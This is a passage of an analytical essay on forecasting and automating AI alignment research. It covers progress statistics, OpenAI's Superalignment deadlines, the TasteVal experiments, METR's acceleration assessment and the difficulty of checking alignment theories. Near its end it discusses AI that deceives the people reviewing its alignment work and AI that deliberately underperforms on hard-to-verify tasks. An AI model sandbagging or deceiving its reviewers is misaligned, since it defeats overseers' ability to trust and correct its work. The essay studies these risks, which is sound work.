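Sixfold is the middle of a very wide range. The three families gave central estimates of 4, 5 and 20, and statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50. Some of the gain may also come from the bigger computers, because many new techniques help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with an invented example of a technique that gives a 1.1-fold gain at one scale and a 4-fold gain at another. The measured rate therefore depends on the size of the training runs used to measure it.

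Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had usually overestimated the number.

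Overall progress can be steady even if nobody can predict the individual improvements. Suppose that researchers find sixty small improvements in an average year, at random times, and that each makes training 3 per cent more efficient. The yearly gain is then 1.03⁶⁰, or about 5.9 times. The number of improvements will vary by chance, but in about seven years out of ten it will be between 52 and 68, and the gain will be between 4.7 and 7.5 times. If researchers instead found one big idea in an average year, and each idea brought a sixfold gain, 37 per cent of years would bring no progress and 26 per cent would bring a gain of at least 36 times. The actual record looks more like the first case.

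Suppose somebody needs one of those improvements in particular. If researchers are looking for 1,200 possible improvements and find sixty in a year, the needed one has a 5 per cent chance of being among them. The total number found will almost certainly rise about as usual, whether or not it includes that one.

Sometimes a single idea visibly affects the overall trend in capabilities. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports the same change on a related index and notes that it roughly coincided with reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Someone who extended the old trend in September 2024 would have underestimated the next year's models only slightly, but could not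 have predicted from the trend that reasoning models were coming.

These figures all describe capability. Forecasters have no comparable series from which to extrapolate a date for solving alignment, because researchers can only measure how models behave while people can still correct them, and Soares's worry about the first critical try concerns how models behave once people no longer can.

### OpenAI's deadlines

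In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to solve the core technical problems of aligning a superintelligence within four years. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run many copies of it. OpenAI acknowledged that success was not guaranteed.

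The team's best-known experiment tested how well a weak supervisor could train a stronger AI. Collin Burns, whose earlier method had impressed Guzey, worked on it with several colleagues. They used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label examples, which it did with many mistakes, and then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reported that GPT-4 performed far better than the weaker model, typically close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The researchers could measure this because they had the correct answers, which people supervising a superintelligence often would not have.

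OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The four-year deadline therefore lapsed for reasons that provide little evidence about how hard alignment is, much as the Paris Academy's book on plants stopped when a minister changed priorities. A research schedule also depends on the institution continuing to fund the work.

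In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it might totally fail to meet these goals. The earlier Superalignment deadline was for a solution, whereas these were for systems that might help find solutions. Such systems are easier to schedule because they need abilities that have been improving along measurable trends.

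OpenAI's September 2026 deadline has passed, and whether the company met its goal depends on what one expects of an intern. Leading models can now plan and run short experiments with little help, which would be enough by a generous standard. By a stricter one, they still have weaknesses in judgement that a good supervisor would want to train out of a human intern before relying on the results. Tests published that autumn, described below, show both the ability and the weaknesses. OpenAI's target date for the true researcher is more than a year away.

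### Would more people help?

Yudkowsky expected alignment to take much longer than four years. In a 2023 article for *Time*, he noted that AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its present abilities, and thought that making a superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. That would put a solution in the 2050s. This is a rough comparison more than an estimate, and calendar years are a poor unit for it because a year of AI research in 1965, with few researchers and very slow computers, produced much less progress than a year does now.

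Soares thought extra people would not shorten the wait by much, because he saw little sign that alignment researchers "stack". By this he meant that four times as many good researchers would finish the job in about a quarter of the time. Every researcher capable of opening up a new direction seemed to open up a different one. Paul Christiano's programme did not speed up Yudkowsky's, and Adam Shimi did not speed up either of them. Soares thought assistants and good administration could perhaps double a leader's pace. He had tried and failed to get several leaders to work in one direction, though he allowed that someone else might succeed.

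In his simplest model, every direction leads to a solution after exactly thirty years, so pursuing a hundred directions takes as long as pursuing one. Soares called the model crude and pointed out that real paths differ in length. The amount of variation greatly affects how soon the first success comes. The table gives the average number of years until that success if the directions are independent.

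| Time each direction needs | 1 direction | 4 directions | 20 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30 years | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Anything from 20 to 40 years, all equally likely | 30 | 24 | 21 |
| Same chance of success every year, 30 years on average | 30 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

In the last row, researchers stack perfectly even though they all work alone. So the lack of cooperation that Soares describes does not by itself make new recruits useless. They are of little use if every direction has a long minimum time, as in the first two rows.

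Soares suspects that some breakthroughs take a minimum amount of time, however many people work on them, because some ideas occur only to people who grew up with an earlier generation's partial successes and failures. Chemistry offers some support. Lavoisier relied on Hales's apparatus from the 1720s and on the gases that Black and others had identified since 1756, and a hundred more chemists in 1700 might not have made his discoveries much sooner. But a line of research may also lead nowhere, as Bourdelin's distillations did, so it helps that newcomers choose their own directions when nobody knows which ones will fail.

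All of this assumes human researchers working at human speed.

### Experiments designed by AI

AI systems have become good at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this on eight problems in AI research, which included preparing training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. They wanted to measure judgement separately from programming skill, so they divided the work:

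1. The model under test reads the problem and describes an experiment in words. It may not write or run the code.
2. A second AI, the same version of Claude every time, writes the code, runs it on a single graphics chip and reports the results.
3. The first model reads the report and designs the next experiment. It stops after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in all.
4. The first model chooses its best result, and a program marks it on data that the model has never seen.

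Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, at least two on each problem. Some had recently worked at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing a model and the best human attempt on each problem needed to reach the same score. If the expert reached a score after 40 hours of chip time and a model reached it after 20, the model had a multiplier of 2.

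Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95 per cent range 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert's. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03.

This result bears on Soares's argument about minimum times. The chip ran one experiment after another, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the experiment time. An AI like this shortens the time a line of research takes, which adding more people to other lines can't do.

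The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that. But the estimate for the recent doubling time ranges from 1.7 to 5 months, which means the multiplier could grow anywhere from 5 to 130 times in a year. The models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Newer models got much quicker at reaching the experts' level, but how far they went beyond it improved more gradually.

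Jaffe and Sherburn also put their doubling time into an existing forecasting model, which moved its middle estimate for the arrival of superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that results from one chip and eight tidy problems also hold for the much larger experiments that companies run.

Whether AI has already sped up research inside a company is harder to establish. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined this question at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports METR's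 estimate that research at Anthropic had accelerated over the past year and that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. He uses a model in which the speed of progress depends on labour L, human or artificial, and on the computing C available for experiments:

speed ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45.

If AI quadruples labour while computing stays the same, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast, or four times as fast if the company also quadruples its computing. A company whose researchers have more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more computing, and an observer may then credit AI with the speedup from the extra chips. The exponents behind these figures are assumptions, although Tadepalli says his main conclusion does not depend on them.

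A third explanation gives AI assistance even less credit. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist breaks the capability trend down by company. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once and then held a roughly constant pace. Nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic simply started using reinforcement learning for reasoning at large scale a year later than OpenAI. The data are sparse, and both causes could have contributed. But the question is fair, since nobody credited the 2024 speed-up to AI assistants, which were too weak at the time.

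### Old ideas in new combinations

If solving alignment requires a conceptual breakthrough, speed on well-defined problems may not be enough. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' chosen results. They had an AI search the literature and sort each result into one of four classes, from standard recipes with adjusted settings to results with at least one previously unpublished component. None of the 540 fell into the last class, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs.

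The human experts invented nothing either. Seventy-two per cent of their results combined known components, 20 per cent adjusted a known recipe, and 8 per cent changed a component's structure. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time for anyone to invent something, or the problems may not have required invention. The test therefore shows that AI can beat good researchers at ordinary research, but not whether it can do research that requires invention.

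The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it reports that none of them met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which matters for any plan in which AI systems judge one another's research.

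Jaffe and Sherburn saw something similar in their transcripts. The best human experts first measured how much a result varied when only the random starting point changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment this way.

Djajadikerta thinks the difficulty goes deeper than poor research habits. His *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that current AI excels at prediction within an existing framework but is not set up to replace it. His best example is the physician William Farr, who mapped deaths from cholera in London in 1849 and found that they fell steadily with height above the Thames. Farr thought that bad air collected in low places, but the low districts were actually closer to contaminated river water. An AI trained on his records could have predicted the next outbreak very well, but it could not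 have found a microbe in the water, because nobody had recorded anything about microbes.

He also cites researchers who trained a model on ten million simulated solar systems. The model learned to predict the planets' orbits accurately without representing gravity. A model trained on Bourdelin's 3,015 pages might likewise have predicted how much oil and ash a new plant would yield without representing sugar or starch.

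This is a strong objection to learning from a fixed set of records. It is weaker against a system that can choose its own experiments, as the models in *TasteVal* did, since such a system could test the water. Djajadikerta's other point still holds. A program that learns chess by playing against itself finds startling new moves because the rules determine who won. Science has no agreed rule for which of two frameworks is better, so an AI that proposes new ideas will probably judge them by how well they fit accepted ones. By that standard, chemists who believed in phlogiston would have rated the suggestion that lead is simpler than its calx poorly.

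### Proofs, theories and who can check them

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. People then only need to confirm that the statement proved is the theorem they had in mind and that the checker is sound. They don't have to follow the reasoning or trust whoever found the proof, human or AI.

A theory of alignment has no automatic checker like the one Lean provides for mathematical proofs. Researchers could state parts of a theory in Lean, but they would first have to agree on a mathematical definition of an AI that reliably pursues what people intend, and they haven't. They could also test parts of it by experiment, but a conclusive test would mean giving a superintelligence a real chance to take control, which is too dangerous to run.

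A small calculation shows why this matters when AI supplies the ideas. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 solutions, of which ten are right, and human reviewers accept every right one and catch 95 per cent of the wrong ones. About fifty wrong solutions will get through with the ten right ones, so five out of six accepted solutions are wrong. A computer checker that catches every error would leave only the ten right ones. A second, equally good group of reviewers would cut the wrong ones to two or three, but only if the two groups miss different errors.

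The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that developers can have an AI keep proposing ideas until the ideas are too complicated for anyone to spot the flaws, but the flaws will still be there. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI able to solve alignment would be clever enough to deceive the people checking its work. As evidence that institutions are bad at recognising good advice, they cite password rules. The official American guidelines dropped the demand for hard-to-remember strings of symbols in 2017, but many banks still insisted on them in 2025. The example is modest, since a silly password rule does a bank's customers little harm and the better advice did win official approval.

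Anthropic measured more directly how often alignment researchers agree by asking experienced safety researchers which of two proposed experiments was more promising. At first they agreed with other researchers only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion and dropping the cases where people were unsure raised this to 68 per cent. For the final set of 92 pairs, Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the chosen answer 77 per cent of the time. These proposals were for ordinary experiments, so researchers are unlikely to agree more often about abstract theories.

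In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes research that raises a measurable score, ordinary experimental science, and what he calls conceptual research, in which neither experiments nor formal proofs help much. His definition depends on how people can check an idea, not how original it is. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions, so it doesn't count as conceptual research in his sense, and neither does Lavoisier's oxygen theory. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about automating the alignment research that resembles ordinary science, and more worried about the part that resembles philosophy.

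A critic replied that ordinary science also depends on ideas that no experiment supplies. His example was how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical messenger they have released. Some sources give about one millisecond and others about ten. Repeating the measurements would confirm both figures, so someone has to suspect a mistaken assumption before anyone can test it. The critic thinks the shorter figure is the time the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between the cells, and that the people who measured it wrongly assumed the cells were reabsorbing it.

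Carlsmith agreed, but thought that scientists could probably test the suspicion once a person or an AI had raised it. The critic answered that when an AI reports that a paper has missed something, a person can usually check, but when it reports that the paper looks fine, nobody can check that nothing is missing. Van Helmont's willow experiment is an old example, because his account included every weight except that of a gas he had not thought of.

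Carlsmith answered that every science has this problem, so companies will have strong commercial reasons to train AI systems that notice missing ideas. He saw no reason why an AI should be much worse at this in alignment than in biology, unless it was deliberately holding back. He still expected the more philosophical part of alignment to be harder. Another participant thought the real division was between work that is easy to verify and work that is hard to verify, and added that contrary evidence eventually rules out bad scientific ideas, while bad philosophical ones can last forever.

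An AI that deliberately underperformed would also be hardest to catch in work that is hard to verify. If it did much less than it could on a theoretical question with no set way to grade answers, readers would probably conclude that the question was hard.

On four of their problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores from the model and did not tell it how they would mark the result. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. Four problems are too few to rule out chance, and the comparison is a little unfair to the models because the human experts who set the standard could see their scores. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data and often got misleading results. Alignment researchers, human or artificial,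 also have to build their own tests, but they have no hidden score to check those tests against afterwards.
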